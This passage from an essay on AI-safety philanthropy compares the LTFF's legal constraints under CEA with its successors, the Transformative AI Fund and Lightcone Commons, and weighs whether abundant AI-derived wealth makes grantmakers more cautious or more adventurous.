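These restrictions overlap with the fund's more unusual grants, because unknown people and new ventures often have no charity behind them. But a project's chance of success doesn't determine whether it is restricted. A university's twenty-year programme in pure theory may raise no legal questions despite a tiny chance of success, while a start-up that sells a well-tested tool for checking AI systems may be awkward for a charity to fund even if it is almost certain to deliver.

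The effect would also be hard to find in the fund's records. If Parikh decided at the outset not to pursue a grant, nobody scored it, so it could not appear among the near misses. More donations would not have led the fund to make the grant, because the obstacle was the risk to the host.

It is unclear when this began. Parikh wrote that it happened "over time", and the LTFF had belonged to a larger charity throughout. In September 2023 Zhang already suspected that the fund might not be allowed to pay for campaigns for legislation, so some of the apparent caution during the shortage could have had a legal cause. But Zhang was still advertising the fund's tolerance for bad publicity in late 2024, before the merger with CEA, so the limits may have tightened afterwards.

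### The Transformative AI Fund

The two main successors set out to support early and unusual projects in different ways.

| | LTFF | Transformative AI Fund | Lightcone Commons, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Longtermist projects, mostly AI in practice | AI and its consequences | Anything a participating funder will pay for |
| Who decides | Mostly part-time managers | A full-time team | Each funder, with or without evaluators |
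| Size of grants | From under $1,000 to several hundred thousand | Typically $10,000–150,000 | No set range |
| Money at the start | Not applicable | About $0.9 million from the LTFF | $15–25 million expected |

Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund, after working on AI in venture capital and leading AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. Lundin's team praised the LTFF for backing small, early and speculative projects, and wanted to "double down" on them. The team also follows hits-based giving.

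Lundin's team bases its reasoning on an expected increase in funding. Nan Ransohoff has estimated that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to what people intend to give to charity. The team believes that the field has too few organisations to use such sums well, and that new ones often need a first grant of about $25,000 before a large funder will consider them. Someone with a secure job may also refuse to spend months looking for that first grant. If this is right, the expected increase makes small risky grants more valuable, since they create the organisations that can use the money later.

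The new fund does not cover everything the LTFF did. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* rules out work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons for now, unless it also involves AI. The fund welcomes projects on digital sentience but expects few of them. Grants usually start at $10,000, whereas 30% of the LTFF's published grants from May 2023 to March 2024 were for that amount or less. The fund will pay for training, but its emphasis on founding organisations continues the move away from individual beginners that Zhang had described.

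The legal limits may also continue, because the fund is part of CEA. The fund accepts the kinds of applications that Parikh found difficult, including advocacy, and Parikh understood that CEA was improving its procedures for them. If the fund soon makes grants to for-profit companies and policy groups, that would suggest better administration was enough to solve much of the problem.

Lundin's team promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, with figures by subject and grant size and assessments of impact. Until the first report is published, the fund has only said that it intends to tolerate failure.

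### Lightcone Commons

The LTFF planned to spend about $2 million of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) listed eight funders expected to give a total of roughly $24 million in the first round. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz, who funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving, offered about $5 million. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund planned to contribute about as much as the LTFF.

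Each funder ranks the projects it would like to support, or chooses evaluators and follows their rankings. Funders who want the same project share the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if only Tallinn, with $10 million, and the LTFF, with $2 million, wanted to fund a $60,000 project, Tallinn would pay $50,000 and the LTFF $10,000. If only the LTFF wanted to fund it, it would pay the full $60,000.

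If one LTFF manager scored a project 5 and two others scored it 1, its average of 2.33 would normally miss a bar of 2.5. On Lightcone Commons, no funder can veto another's choice, so the same project needs only one funder who trusts its supporter enough.

The platform also lets chosen people make small grants immediately, without asking anyone. If the next round supports the same project, money from that round repays the person who made the first grant. Habryka hoped this would encourage risk-taking. But evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders give on their advice, which may discourage risk-taking if busy funders prefer advice they can easily follow.

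Individuals, for-profit companies and groups that campaign on legislation can all apply. This removes some of the difficulties Parikh had at CEA, although some funders can give only to charitable work. Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A reader of the closure notice replied that the choice of recipients posed a more important conflict, because in such a small field many of them would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing.

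Lightcone Commons has since chosen the first round's grants and published a report on them. Even a very adventurous set of grants would be weak evidence about the LTFF, because the LTFF was to supply only about 8% of the expected money and had by then decided to close.

### Caution when money is plentiful

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, warned that new donors would by default give to "legible, safe choices", or to cautious organisations that pass money on, and would miss small and weird projects. Mowshowitz was an evaluator for Lightcone Commons and was recommending it as the remedy. Still, if wealthy donors are cautious because they are busy and new to the field, more money can come with more caution, which is a reason to doubt the test that this period seems to provide.

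Time was also scarce at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where Mowshowitz helped to choose grants in 2026. The fund had more money than before and much better projects to spend it on, but it also had a very large number of applications. More than 200 were left after a first screening, and each evaluator was supposed to spend about 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz worked much longer than that and still felt short of time. Even with a larger budget, an evaluator with so little time has the same temptation to favour familiar names as an overworked LTFF manager had in 2023.

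In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) instead saw too little caution, sensing a return to the freewheeling grants of 2022, and asked which of those grants had done the most harm. This was one person's impression, but it is consistent with the idea that plentiful money makes funders bolder.

The new money may not last either. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose most of their value or revenue, say 80%, within two years. One person Chen consulted thought the chance was not that low, and cited an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude. Tallinn and Moskovitz had together offered about $15 million of the first round's $24 million, and Chen suspected that much of their wealth was tied to AI.
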